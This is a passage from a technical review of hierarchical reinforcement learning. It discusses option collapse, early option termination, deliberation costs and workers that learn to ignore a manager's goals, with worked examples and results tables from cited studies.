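| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.37 |

They suggest that the options may all be similar at low weights, while at high weights the options may be too different to be useful, so the agent falls back on single actions. The error was largest when the options were longest. Making the options differ more than the task requires seems to have made the agent match the expert less closely.

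**Giving options different rewards.** In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) train options on separate rewards instead of a shared return. They trained agents on up to 30 billion frames of NetHack, a dungeon game. One option was rewarded for increases in the game score and another for increases in health, while the upper level learned from the score alone. The best action in a given state can then depend on which option is running, so the argument that trained options become copies no longer applies.

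The upper level called the score option more often but kept using both. On average, the score option gained points and lost health, and the health option recovered health. These averages do not compare the options in the same states, since the upper level presumably calls the health option when the character is hurt. Still, options with separate rewards would probably not behave alike. The method requires someone to supply suitable rewards. When Henaff and colleagues trained a hierarchical agent on the task reward alone, it did no better than one-level agents.

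Several tasks can play the same role as several rewards. *Reusable Options through Gradient-based Meta Learning* (2022) describes collapse as common when an agent learns terminations on a single task, and uses fewer options than tasks in training so that the agent has to combine options. *Learning Abstract Options* (2018) reports on an option-critic agent with 16 options that learned many Atari games at once. One option was associated mainly with Atlantis (77.0%) and another with Assault (56.9%), so the choice of option varied with the game. This is weaker evidence that the worker responds to the chosen option, because the worker can already identify the game from the screen.

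### When one option is enough

All these remedies treat collapse as a fault. If one policy can solve the task, an upper level that settles on a single good option may have found a solution, and forcing it to use others would waste training.

In option-critic's original four-room experiments, agents with more options reached the goal faster. Liu and Jing traced this apparent benefit of hierarchy to a fault in the sub-policies. With the original settings, the algorithm multiplies an action's advantage by 250 before adjusting the sub-policy's preferences. An advantage of 0.032 is enough to raise the probability of an action from 25% to over 99.9%. The option then almost never tries anything else in that cell, even if the action was poor. Extra options help because the options seldom all fail in the same cell.

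To test this explanation, they trained agents for 500 episodes and made two copies of each. One copy continued as before, and the other took a random action 10% of the time. After another 500 episodes, they evaluated both copies without the random actions. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal over 350 matched pairs, across five versions of the maze's dynamics.

| Number of options | Training as before | Training with random actions |
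|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 |

A single option with some exploration did about as well as eight without exploration, and it improved in all 350 pairs. Once exploration had repaired the sub-policies, adding options made the agent slower. In a second version of the task, where every step had a penalty and the random actions continued throughout training, the time to the goal rose from 36.5 steps with one option to 85.0 with eight.

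Klissarov and Precup's agent also scored lower on a walking task when it had more options: 617 with two, 574 with four and 535 with eight. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Complex 3D Environments* (2023) studied an agent whose commands were latent goals and found that the least diverse set of commands was among the best performers. The paper's explanation is that extra commands help only if they simplify the upper level's problem.

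However, the four rooms are a small maze, and a single policy that is enough in principle can still be hard to learn. Henaff and colleagues found that one-level agents solved all the standard layouts of a simulated maze task after enough training, so they designed a harder layout in which the agent must first move away from the goal. Their hierarchical agent, with five options and separate rewards, reached the goal in about 70% of attempts. The one-level agents stayed at zero, even with the same additional rewards. An agent that collapsed onto one option early in training would probably have failed in the same way.

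A practical check is to train an agent with only one option, tuning its exploration just as carefully, and compare the returns. If it does equally well, the collapse has not reduced the return on that task. The operator may still have lost a useful option. For example, if the goal is always in the east, an option that leads to the south hallway earns no reward, so training on return does nothing to preserve it.

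## Options that end after every step

Training on return can also produce options that end almost immediately. When Harb and colleagues trained option-critic on Atari games without a correction for this, the average termination probability quickly rose to 100%, so each option ran for a single step. This can happen even when the agent has several distinct options and its upper level chooses sensibly among them.

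### How training on return raises β

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, derived the update for the termination function. Suppose option o is running when the agent arrives in state s. With probability 1 − β the option continues, which is worth Q(s, o). With probability β it ends and the upper level chooses again, which is worth V(s). The expected return on arrival is

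(1 − β) Q(s, o) + β V(s)

Slightly raising the termination probability β changes the expected return on arriving in state s in proportion to V(s) − Q(s, o), which is the negative of the option's advantage A(s, o). The *termination gradient* sums this effect over the states the agent reaches. Training therefore raises β where the running option has a negative advantage and lowers it where the advantage is positive.

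Whether β can fall depends on how the algorithm computes V(s). In the four-room implementation that Liu and Jing study, V(s) is the value of the best option, so no option can have a positive advantage and β can never fall. If two options are worth 1.00 and 0.98, their advantages are 0 and −0.02, and the update raises β for the worse option and leaves it unchanged for the better one.

Bacon and colleagues' theorem defines V(s) as the average over the upper level's own choices, which softens this a little. An upper level that picks the best option 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random has

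V = 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.999

The advantages are then +0.001 and −0.019. β can now fall for the better option, but the update that lengthens that option is one-nineteenth the size of the update that shortens the other.

With exact values, only the worse option would end quickly. But Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Termination Critic* that another option often appears better during training only because the value estimates are noisy. Suppose the two options are equally good, and each is ahead half the time, with estimates of 1.00 and 0.98. The average advantage of each is (0.001 − 0.019) / 2 = −0.009, so β rises for both. This may be common, since options that learn from the same return tend to become alike, and noise then determines which one appears better.

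Ending an option early also doesn't lower the return, because the upper level can pick the same option again and the agent then acts as if the option had continued. Bacon and colleagues expected their gradient to shorten options over time for this reason, since single actions are enough to solve any fully observed task. In their Atari experiments, they added 0.01 to the advantage to counteract this shortening. In the noisy example, that would change the average advantage from −0.009 to +0.001, just enough to stop the drift. With this correction and two options, their agent learned to play Seaquest, a submarine game, by moving upward under one option and downward under the other.

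The initial value of β also matters. In their four-room experiment, Bacon and colleagues set all weights to zero, which makes every β equal to 0.5. If β can only rise from there, no option can last more than two steps on average. Their maps show higher termination probabilities near the doorways, and in this respect the learned options resemble the hallway options that Sutton and colleagues wrote by hand. But the maps do not show that the options last long enough to cross a room.

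### Charging for each ending

Harb and colleagues subtract a *deliberation cost* η from the reward whenever an option ends, to represent the computation needed to choose the next one. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, the average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99, this is η for an option that always ends after one step and about 0.11η for an option with κ = 0.9. The penalty applies even when the upper level picks the same option again, so ending and restarting an option now reduces the reward.

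In the termination gradient, the advantage A becomes A + η. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes η as the margin by which another option must be better than the current one to replace it. In the example with values of 1.00 and 0.98, setting η to 0.05 changes the advantages from 0 and −0.02 to +0.05 and +0.03. If the upper level explores 10% of the time, they become +0.051 and +0.031. Both advantages are positive in either case, so β falls for both options and neither replaces the other.

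In a single state this sacrifices at most 0.02 of return. But if the difference between the options stays below 0.05 throughout the task, whichever option starts will run for the whole episode, which is one way an agent collapses onto one option. A useful η lies between the differences that are too small to matter and those that matter. At a junction where the options are worth 1.00 and 0.70, for example, the worse one has a total of −0.25, so it still learns to end.

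The deliberation cost seems to have worked in Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. Options that ended at every step without the cost lasted for long stretches with it, and ended mainly at intersections, where the agent had to choose a direction. Harb and colleagues confirm that each stretch was an uninterrupted run of one option.

The scores below come from the version in which the termination update counts only the immediate charge:

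| Deliberation cost η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A penalty for ending options cannot raise the best possible game score, so the gains presumably came from easier learning. All four scores fell again as the penalty rose from 0.02 to 0.03. The table gives one figure per setting and no measure of spread, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. When the update also counted the penalties an agent would incur later, the results were erratic. The Asterix score was 700 with a penalty of 0.01 and 8,700 with a penalty of 0.025.

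The right cost also depends on the size of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten raises the difference from 0.02 to 0.2, and a cost of 0.05 no longer prevents the worse option from ending. Harb and colleagues found that the same cost reduced terminations by different amounts in different games, which they attribute to the difference in returns. In Harutyunyan and colleagues' experiments, option-critic with a deliberation cost tended to learn termination probabilities of either 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere.

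Shen and Henderson (2026), in *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, apply the deliberation cost to a system in which switching options takes time. A mixture-of-experts language model has many small networks, or experts, in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). If the experts do not all fit in the processor's memory, loading new ones slows the model down. Shen and Henderson gave each layer of gpt-oss-20b a controller that selects 16 of the 32 experts as its option and decides how long to keep them. The controller's reward measures how closely the modified model's predictions match those of the original.

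The original model's own choices would have required a new set at 55% to 59% of tokens. With the cost η at 0.02, this fell to about 4%, so a set lasted roughly 24 tokens. With η at 0.04, it fell to 1.2%, or roughly 83 tokens per set. Accuracy on a mathematics test dropped from 71.5% for the original model to 64.0% with η at 0.02 and 55.0% with η at 0.04. A model restricted permanently to its 16 most-used experts scored 53.5%, so switching very rarely was hardly better on this test than never switching. On the two other tests, the controller with η at 0.04 scored 7.5 points higher than the fixed set. Shen and Henderson trained each setting only once and used 200 questions per test, so most scores have a margin of error of six or seven points. Still, accuracy fell with each increase in η on all three tests.

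### Ending in predictable places

Harutyunyan and colleagues remove the task reward from the termination update altogether. Their algorithm trains the sub-policies on reward as usual, but it trains β to make an option's end state predictable. The quantity to minimise is

H(X | o)

the entropy of the state X in which option o ends, taken over all the states in which the option starts. An option that reaches the east hallway from anywhere in the room has an entropy of zero. An option that ends after one step stays close to wherever it began, so if it starts equally often in 16 cells, its end states are about as spread out, with an entropy of roughly 4 bits. Options that end at every step therefore score badly.

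The starting states must be pooled when measuring how predictable an option's end state is. In a maze without slipping, an option that always ends after one step has a perfectly predictable end state from each cell. Only the pooled measure depends on whether the option reaches the same end state from different starting cells.

To train β, the algorithm learns a model of where each option will end from each state. To make an option end in a given state more often, the update raises β there and lowers it in other states from which the option is likely to reach that state. The objective does not favour any particular state, but in a small test problem the algorithm settled on the one the option visited most, provided β did not start too low there. Noise in the value estimates cannot affect this update directly, because the update does not compare the options' values.

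In a four-room maze that the agent saw as an image, the goal moved among eight locations every 20 episodes. The upper level could see the goal, but the options could not. With the new method, options ended mostly in small regions, though not always in just one region per option. The method learned faster on average than option-critic with a deliberation cost. That average covered all the settings the researchers tried, so the older method's sensitivity to η lowered its result. The older method might have done better with a carefully tuned η.

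The researchers also tested each method's options in a planner that ran ten rounds of value iteration for every possible goal. The planner did only slightly better with options from option-critic with a deliberation cost than with single actions alone. With options from the Termination Critic, it did about as well as with the better sets of options that the researchers had built to head for random locations.

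An option that never ends has no end states, so a careless calculation of the new objective gives it a perfect score. The algorithm did not exploit this flaw in the experiments, but Harutyunyan and colleagues call a general guarantee against it an open problem. The objective also scores each option separately, so several options could all end in the same hallway. The options in these experiments did behave differently from one another, which the researchers attribute partly to training on several goals.

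### A cost that depends on the alternatives

Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, keep the charge for ending an option but let the agent learn its size. The target for the cost is

C(s, o) = max{0, Q(s, o) − value of the best other option in s}

If the options are worth 1.00 and 0.98, the penalty is 0.02 for ending the better one and zero for ending the worse one. The agent cannot learn this penalty by maximising its return, because the penalty is subtracted from the return and the agent would set it to zero. Ammoura and colleagues instead train a separate predictor to match the target.

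The table compares the rules on the same pair of options. A positive number lowers β and a negative number raises it. The last row leaves out a discount factor close to 1.

| Termination rule | Option worth 1.00 | Option worth 0.98 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return, with V as the maximum | 0 | −0.02 | β never falls |
| Return, with 10% exploration | +0.001 | −0.019 | The better option lasts, but noise easily reverses this |
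| Fixed cost of 0.05, with V as the maximum | +0.05 | +0.03 | Neither option hands over |
| Learned cost, with V as the maximum | +0.02 | −0.02 | The better option lasts and the worse one ends |

When V is the maximum, adding the learned cost amounts to comparing each option with its best rival. This should also remove the drift caused by noise. If two equally good options alternate in leading by 0.02, the pushes of +0.02 and −0.02 cancel on average. The rule also adjusts to the scale of the rewards, because the cost grows with the differences in value.

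Ammoura and colleagues tested the method in a four-room maze, using four options and ten training runs per method. Every method reached the goal in all test episodes.

| Method | Steps to goal | Endings per episode | Changes of option per episode | Steps per option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option-critic | 26.6 | 17.1 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Fixed cost, η = 0.005 | 33.0 | 18.5 | 10.3 | 1.7 |
| Fixed cost, η = 0.01 | 30.2 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
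| Cost that shrinks as an option lasts longer | 68.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 27.3 |
| Learned cost | 19.1 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The counts of endings and changes show that the upper level picked the same option again after more than half of the endings in plain option-critic, compared with about a quarter with the learned cost. The longest-lasting options, at 27 steps, came with by far the longest routes. The learned cost gave the shortest routes, but its options lasted only three steps on average, far too few to carry the robot across a room.

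In Pinball, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles, the researchers moved the goal after 250 episodes. In the next ten episodes, the agent with the learned cost reached the new goal 52% of the time, compared with 18% for a fixed cost and 15% for the cost that shrinks with duration. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 27 to 38 percentage points.

The fixed cost was probably a weak baseline in this task. Its η was 0.02, while reaching the goal earned 10,000 points. Unless the researchers rescaled the rewards during training, a cost that small would hardly have affected when options ended. The Pinball results also cover success and speed but not how long options lasted, so the faster recovery may not come from better-timed switching. Ammoura and colleagues add that the method depends on ranking the options correctly, that the learned cost may lag behind when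 the task changes, and that they have no proof that the values and costs converge when learned together.

### Whether return-trained termination helps at all

Liu and Jing argue that a termination rule trained on return has nothing to contribute. They take the rule that such training is heading for to be

continue if Q(s, o) > V(s), and otherwise end

If the upper level always picks the option with the highest value, and V(s) is that highest value, then Q(s, o) can never exceed V(s). The option therefore ends at every step, and the agent behaves exactly as if β were fixed at 1. A rule that continues an option when Q(s, o) = V(s) would let the best option keep running, but the upper level would pick that option anyway. The agent therefore takes the same actions under either rule, unless several options tie for the highest value.

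The result changes if the upper level explores but the termination rule does not. Liu and Jing's example has one recurring state and two options. The good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, and the bad option always gives 0.5. The upper level adds a bonus to the estimated value of options it has rarely tried, while the termination rule uses the estimates without the bonus.

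1. The agent tries the good option twice and receives nothing both times, which happens with probability 1/16. Its estimate for the good option is now 0.
2. The agent then tries the bad option, whose estimate is 0.5, and keeps it running.
3. The bonus for the good option grows until the upper level would choose it.
4. The termination rule compares 0.5 with 0 and lets the bad option continue. The upper level's choice never takes effect, so the agent never corrects its estimate.

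From then on the agent loses 0.25 per step. *Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with always making the best choice. Averaged over lucky and unlucky starts, the regret after T steps is at least (T − 2)/64 with this rule, and at most 64 ln T + 2.1 if options end at every step. After a million steps, the regret is at least 15,600 with the rule and at most about 890 without it.

The interruption result of Sutton and colleagues assumes exact values and a fixed upper-level policy. Here the values are estimates, and the termination rule blocks the experience that would correct them. But the rule can also help by preventing pointless exploration, as when the good option always gives a reward of 1, the bad one always gives 0, and the agent starts on the good one. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for return-trained termination, but it does not show that such a rule is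 always harmful.

Liu and Jing then compared learned termination with forcing options to end after every step. In their four-room maze with a reward only at the goal, the result reversed as they added options. With two options, learned termination took 12% to 24% fewer steps, depending on the maze's dynamics. With four, the difference was at most 5% either way, and with eight, learned termination took 11% to 37% more steps. This fits the theorem, since an upper level with more options has more to explore, so a rule that blocks exploration should do more harm.

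The results with neural networks were inconclusive in two continuous versions of the maze. With eight options, learned termination took 29% fewer steps in one version and 16% more in the other, but both 95% intervals included zero (−59% to +20% and −18% to +65%).

These comparisons used the number of steps during training, when the agents were still exploring. For a version of the maze with a penalty on every step, Liu and Jing calculated the expected number of steps exactly from the finished agents, with exploration inside the options turned off:

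| Number of options | Learned termination | Forced ending at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

The interval for the difference included zero in every row. The improvement from 962.5 to 117.4 steps was almost the same when every option ended after one step, so it cannot depend on options lasting longer. As the previous section described, Liu and Jing attribute the apparent benefit of extra options to poor exploration inside the sub-policies.

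The experiment is weaker evidence about options that last many steps. Liu and Jing kept the original algorithm's settings except for the features they were testing. If those settings include starting every β at 0.5, and β can only rise, then their learned options lasted at most about two steps on average. The table would then compare options averaging one to two steps with options lasting exactly one. This shows that return-trained termination contributed almost nothing in this maze, but it does not test what a ten-step option would contribute.

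### A nuisance or a consequence of the objective

Harb and colleagues present the drift towards β = 1 as a degeneracy that a suitable penalty can control, and Harutyunyan and colleagues attribute it partly to noisy estimates. Liu and Jing object that these accounts treat the drift as "an empirical nuisance to engineer around". They think it comes from training on return itself, and they call the existing remedies stopgaps because they hold β away from 1 without removing the cause.

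Noise in the value estimates helps explain why β rises even for options that are just as good as their rivals, but removing it would not be enough to produce lasting commitments. With exact values, an option could continue for as long as it was the best one, but the upper level would have picked it again at each of those steps anyway. As soon as another option became even slightly better, ending the current one would increase return. Liu and Jing therefore seem to be right about return as an objective.

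Their proofs do not cover changed objectives, and they explicitly leave open whether a deliberation cost or a predictability objective provably helps. Calling a deliberation cost a stopgap assumes that return is all that matters. With a deliberation cost of η, an agent that ends its option at every step is penalized by η each time, so fixing β at 1 is no longer guaranteed to be among the best rules. In Shen and Henderson's language model, the cost represents time the system would spend loading experts, while in an Atari game it is mainly a setting to tune. The proofs also assume that the agent observes the full state, which a robot with a camera often does not.

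The remedies would also differ in how long the robot follows an operator's command. Suppose the operator sets "south hallway" in a state where the agent values it at 0.98 and "east hallway" at 1.00. Training on return alone raises β for the south option there, so the option tends to end almost immediately. The learned cost has the same effect, because it is zero for ending the less valuable option. With a fixed cost of 0.05, the robot would keep going south until that option's value fell more than 0.05 below the alternative's. With the Termination Critic, it would continue until it reached one of the places where that option usually ends, however highly the agent valued the alternatives. These predictions follow from the update rules, and to test them researchers would have to set the option by hand and count how many steps it lasts.

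## Workers that learn to ignore their goals

The worker is a policy π(a | s, g), which gives the probability of each action a in state s under goal g. Training can make these probabilities almost the same for every g. The manager's goals then have almost no effect on the worker's actions, even if the manager sets different goals in different situations and keeps each one for many steps.

### Why ignoring the goal pays

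Take the earlier agent that succeeds by going to the side its state names. Suppose the worker can already read the state, while the manager, at the start of training, sends "l" or "r" at random. If the worker follows the command with probability p and the state otherwise, its chance of success is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.5 = 1 − p/2

The worker succeeds 75% of the time when p is 0.5 and always when p is 0, so training on task reward lowers p.

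The manager may improve in the meantime. If it sends the right command with probability q, the chance of success is 1 − p(1 − q), so a lower p is better for any q below 1. At q = 1 the worker succeeds whatever p is, so even a perfect manager gives it no incentive to raise p. Improving also becomes harder for the manager as p falls, because a right command leads to success with probability 1 and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. Once p reaches 0, the manager gets the same reward for either.

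The outcome can differ if the manager has information that the worker lacks. If the worker alone is right only 80% of the time, following the manager is better than ignoring it once q exceeds 0.8. But q has to exceed 0.8 before the worker learns to ignore the manager.

Researchers know of this tendency and try to prevent it. Xie, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer*, trained simulated walking robots whose lower level receives a skill vector. They write that giving the policy this vector is not sufficient because the policy is "prone to ignoring it". They give this as a reason for adding another objective, but do not measure how often it happens.

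A worker can also start to ignore its goals partway through an episode. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2022) trained a policy in *ASE* to turn latent vectors into movements of a simulated humanoid with a sword and shield. They warn that such a policy may follow the vector it receives at the start of an episode and ignore any later one. If the vector never changes during a training episode, the policy has no chance to learn to switch. The policy may also be able to continue a movement from the character's state alone, such as running when the character is already in mid-stride.

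### The parallel with posterior collapse

Latent-variable models have a similar problem. A *variational autoencoder* learns to compress each item x, such as a sentence, into a latent vector z and to reconstruct x from it. An encoder supplies a distribution q(z | x), a decoder supplies p(x | z), and training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes making z depend on x, measured against a fixed distribution p(z). A strong decoder that predicts each word from the words before it can model sentences well without z. If using z would improve the reconstruction by 2 bits but increase the penalty by 3, the model scores better by leaving z unused. The encoder then outputs the same distribution for every sentence, which is called *posterior collapse*.

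The worker resembles the decoder because the state already predicts its output, just as the preceding words predict the decoder's. The remedies are related too. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a variant of the autoencoder that adds a mutual-information term to keep z informative, and uses such a term to make a language model respond to a latent input.

The parallel does not extend to the information the upper level has. The encoder receives the sentence that the decoder has to reproduce, so z can carry information the decoder lacks. A manager often receives only the state, which the worker also receives. The objectives also differ. Task return does not penalize the use of information, and following commands lowers the worker's return only while some commands are wrong.

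Researchers can also detect posterior collapse from the encoder's output, because z carries no information about x in a collapsed autoencoder. When a worker ignores its goals, the manager's goals may still vary with the state and match every action, as they did in agent B, so a test for posterior collapse would miss the problem.

### How FeUdal Networks use goals

Vezhnevets and colleagues built several safeguards into FeUdal Networks. At each step the manager computes a latent state s_t from the image and outputs a goal g_t, a vector of length 1 that gives a direction in the space of latent states. The worker, which has its own memory, computes a matrix U_t with a row of 16 numbers for each action. The network adds up the last ten goals and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix φ to get a vector w_t, also of 16 numbers. The action probabilities are

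π_t = softmax(U_t w_t)

where the softmax turns the score of each action into a probability. The goal thus enters only at the last multiplication, after the worker has processed everything it sees.

The intrinsic reward is

r_t^I = (1/c) Σ cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i}), for i from 1 to c

The horizon c is 10. The cosine is 1 if the latent state moved exactly in the direction of the goal, 0 if it moved at right angles to the goal, and −1 if it moved the opposite way. Vezhnevets and colleagues preferred directions to target positions because a worker can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. The same direction can also be useful in many places, as "up" is for a submarine that needs air.

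The worker maximises R + αR^I, where R^I is the intrinsic return. In the two-sided example, suppose success adds 1 to this sum and obeying the command adds α. When the command is right, the worker takes the same action whether it follows the command or the state. When the command is wrong, obeying it loses 1 and gains α, so the worker does better by obeying only if α exceeds 1, however good the manager is.

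The balance is different in an Atari game, because the intrinsic reward arrives at every step while points may be rare. The researchers clipped game rewards to between −1 and 1 and, in their main set of Atari games, gave the worker a discount factor of 0.95. A worker that always moved exactly as directed would have an intrinsic return of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Even with α at 0.1, that return would count for twice as much as an immediate game reward of 1, though real workers presumably follow their goals much less closely. The researchers drew α at random between 0 and 1 in each of 100 runs per method and plotted the average of the best five, so their curves are for agents with favourable settings.

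The manager has a separate update:

∇g_t = A_t^M ∇cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t)

where A_t^M is the manager's advantage, the return minus what the manager expected. Suppose the goal pointed east, the state moved south, and the return was better than expected. The update then turns the goal towards the south. The manager can learn from this without any gradient from the worker's actions, but the derivation assumes that the worker's movements scatter around the direction of the goal. If the worker ignores its goals, the same update turns them towards wherever the worker went in successful runs, and they may come to match its behaviour without influencing it.

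### What the ablations and the fixed-goal test show

Vezhnevets and colleagues compared the full system with versions that each lacked one of these features. They published learning curves and described the ranking in words, but gave no table of final scores.

| Version | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-feudal | The worker's gradients train the manager, and there is no intrinsic reward | Significantly worse than the full system |
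| Gaussian goals | An ordinary policy gradient trains the manager | Significantly worse |
| Absolute goals | Goals are positions instead of directions | Significantly worse |
| Purely feudal | The worker learns from intrinsic reward alone | Better than the three versions above but worse than the full system |

The non-feudal version is the closest to a worker trained on task reward alone, and its low score fits the argument that such a worker learns to ignore its goals. But this version changes both the manager's training and the worker's reward, so we can't tell which change mattered. The curves also measure return rather than how the worker responds to goals, so the non-feudal worker may have responded strongly to goals that didn't help.

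A better test of the intrinsic reward varied its weight α between 0 and 1, with other training settings fixed. Scores rose clearly with α in Gravitar and Amidar, but in other games the best value could be below 1. The worker seems to benefit from following goals in some games and from more freedom in others. This would also explain why the purely feudal version performed worse than the full system.

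Another variant shortened the manager's horizon from ten steps to one. This hurt performance less than the other ablations, so the manager was still somewhat useful when its horizon was no longer than the worker's.

The researchers tested what individual goals did by holding them constant. In Seaquest, the submarine game, they recorded goals that the manager had sent and gave the worker one of them as a constant input for a whole episode. Maps of the submarine's position differed between goals, and one goal made it swim up for air. In a simulated water maze, where the agent searches a pool for a hidden platform, they drew random goals and held each for 200 steps. The agent followed different paths from the same starting point.

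The fixed-goal tests are direct evidence that the worker responds to its goals. They are stronger evidence than the researchers' analysis of goals in Montezuma's Revenge, which looked for the later state that best matched each goal's direction and often found the ladder or the key. A manager that only predicted the worker's route could produce the same result. Prediction cannot explain the differences in the worker's behavior in the fixed-goal tests, because the goal no longer depended on the current state.

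The pictures do not measure the size of the effect, however, and a constant goal probably exaggerates it. Ten identical goals of length 1 add up to a vector of length 10, but ten goals in unrelated directions add up to a length of only about √10, or 3.2. The action scores are proportional to this vector, so a fixed goal could affect them about three times as much as a rapidly changing one. The tests also do not show how much the manager's own choices affected behaviour in normal play.

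### Whether a projection without bias guarantees influence

Vezhnevets and colleagues claim that the manager's goal always influences the policy in their architecture because the matrix φ has no *bias*, a constant that a network adds to its output regardless of the input. With a bias, φ could turn every goal into the same non-zero vector, and the worker could base its policy on that vector. They argue that this is the only way the worker could ignore the manager.

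The claim is partly correct. If the projected goal w_t is zero, every action has the same score and the worker acts at random, so a worker that prefers some actions to others has to use w_t. Reversing the sign of w_t would reverse the worker's ranking of the actions.

But the manager can supply the constant. Its goals always have length 1, so if they hardly change, φ turns them into a nearly constant non-zero vector. The goals can even vary widely, as long as they all have a positive component along some direction, because φ can keep that component and discard the rest.

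To see how little influence may remain, reduce w to a single number and let the worker choose between left and right. In state L it gives left a score of 5w and right a score of 0, and in state R it does the opposite. Suppose the manager's goals only ever produce values of w between 0.8 and 1.2:

| Value of w | Probability of going left in state L |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 98.2% |
| 1.2 | 99.8% |
| −1 | 0.7% |

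Across the range of goals the manager uses, the probability changes by less than two percentage points. A reversed goal would send the agent the wrong way almost every time. This worker resembles agent C, since the manager could redirect it but never sends a goal that would. The missing bias therefore guarantees only that the manager can control the worker, and only with goals that change the projection enough.

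FeUdal Networks also send a random goal at some steps to encourage exploration. Random goals could break the worker's reliance on a constant goal, but summing recent goals weakens their effect. If nine of the last ten unit-length goals point one way and a random one points the opposite way, the sum has length 8 instead of 10 and keeps its direction.

### Hiding the task from the worker

The other remedies change what the worker earns. In the two-sided example with random commands, three kinds of worker score as follows:

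| Worker | Task success | Obedience | Information between command and action, given the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the state | 100% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Goes where the command says | 50% | 100% | 1 bit |
| Goes the opposite way | 50% | 0% | 1 bit |

Training on task success selects the worker that follows the state, while training on obedience selects the one that follows commands. A reward for information favours both workers that respond and does not distinguish between them.

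Dayan and Hinton chose to reward workers only for obeying their commands, a rule called reward hiding. Under this rule, a worker has to read its command, because the right move from the same place depends on the command. Workers do not need to understand commands beforehand. Dayan and Hinton write that, after learning, what a command means to a worker is how it influences the worker's choices, which is close to the definition of worker response used here.

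Information hiding gives managers a coarser view of the maze, but the worker still sees the state. A sub-manager doesn't see the order that its own manager received from above. Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that a sub-manager with this knowledge could sometimes benefit from bypassing its manager. Hiding the order removes that incentive and also keeps the sub-manager's learning problem small. A modern worker that sees the whole image can often infer the task from it, so the same protection would be hard to reproduce.

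The system also updates a manager's estimates only when the levels below made the moves they were ordered to, so a manager gets no credit when a disobedient worker happens to reach a good place. FeUdal Networks do not restrict the manager's updates in this way.

The scheme lengthens training because each sub-manager has to learn to carry out every order it might receive, including orders that are useless for the current goal. Forcing routes through the managers' divisions of the maze also led to some poor moves, such as going north from a cell where south was better. Dayan and Hinton worry more that a manager may be unable to solve the task at all if what happens next depends on details it cannot see inside one of its large regions.

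In exchange, the system kept abilities that its current task did not require. For example, it learned to travel east between two quarters of the maze, although the route to the goal never went that way. An operator who wanted "south hallway" would benefit from this kind of training.

The mixed reward in FeUdal Networks lets the worker correct a bad goal, but it also gives the worker a reason to disregard a good one whenever it sees a more rewarding action. An intrinsic reward also does not force a worker like agent B's, which already reaches every goal it receives, to respond to its goals. Goal relabelling in HIRO, which rewrites past goals to fit what the worker did, raises a related problem.

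### Rewarding behaviour that reveals the goal

A *mutual-information bonus* rewards the worker for behaving in ways that reveal which goal it received. Let G be the goal and τ the behaviour that follows. The mutual information between them is

I(G; τ) = H(G) − H(G | τ)

the uncertainty about the goal beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing the behaviour. The true probability of a goal given the behaviour is usually too hard to compute, so researchers train a predictor q(g | τ) to guess it. A predictor can do no better on average than the true probabilities, so

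I(G; τ) ≥ H(G) + E[log q(g | τ)]

With four equally likely goals, H(G) is 2 bits. If the worker ignores its goal, the predictor gives each goal a probability of 0.25. The base-2 logarithm of 0.25 is −2, so the bound is zero. If the worker's behaviour lets the predictor give the correct goal a probability of 0.9, the logarithm is −0.15 and the bound is 1.85 bits.

The worker can affect only the second term, so its bonus is log q(g | τ). Used alone, this bonus fails if the manager always sends the same goal. Predicting the goal is then trivial, so q is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the worker gets the highest possible bonus whatever it does. Xie, Bharadhwaj and colleagues add random noise to the skills that their upper level selects, partly to prevent this. They also measure the information with the starting state held fixed.

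If the manager always sends the same goal in the same state, the predictor can identify the goal from the starting state alone, and agent B would earn the full bonus even though the formula holds the state fixed. Sending random goals during training prevents this, because the predictor has to rely on the worker's behaviour. However, the worker then spends part of its training on goals that the manager would never choose.

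Shah and colleagues draw their commands at random throughout. Each command is a strategy number z from 1 to 5, which they put before the question they give a language model. There is no manager. For each token the model writes, the bonus is

log [p(token | question, z) / average of p(token | question, z′) over all z′]

with the preceding tokens held fixed as well. If all five numbers make a token equally likely, the ratio is 1 and the bonus is zero. If only the current number would lead to that token, the ratio is 5 and the bonus is about 1.6.

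In a small arithmetic task, each model received three digits and had to combine two of them into an expression equal to the third. The researchers trained one model on correctness alone and another on correctness plus the bonus. They measured *pass@1*, the success rate of a single attempt, and *pass@5*, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds when each uses a different z.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@5 |
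|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.793 | 0.793 |
| Correctness and bonus | 0.390 | 0.897 |

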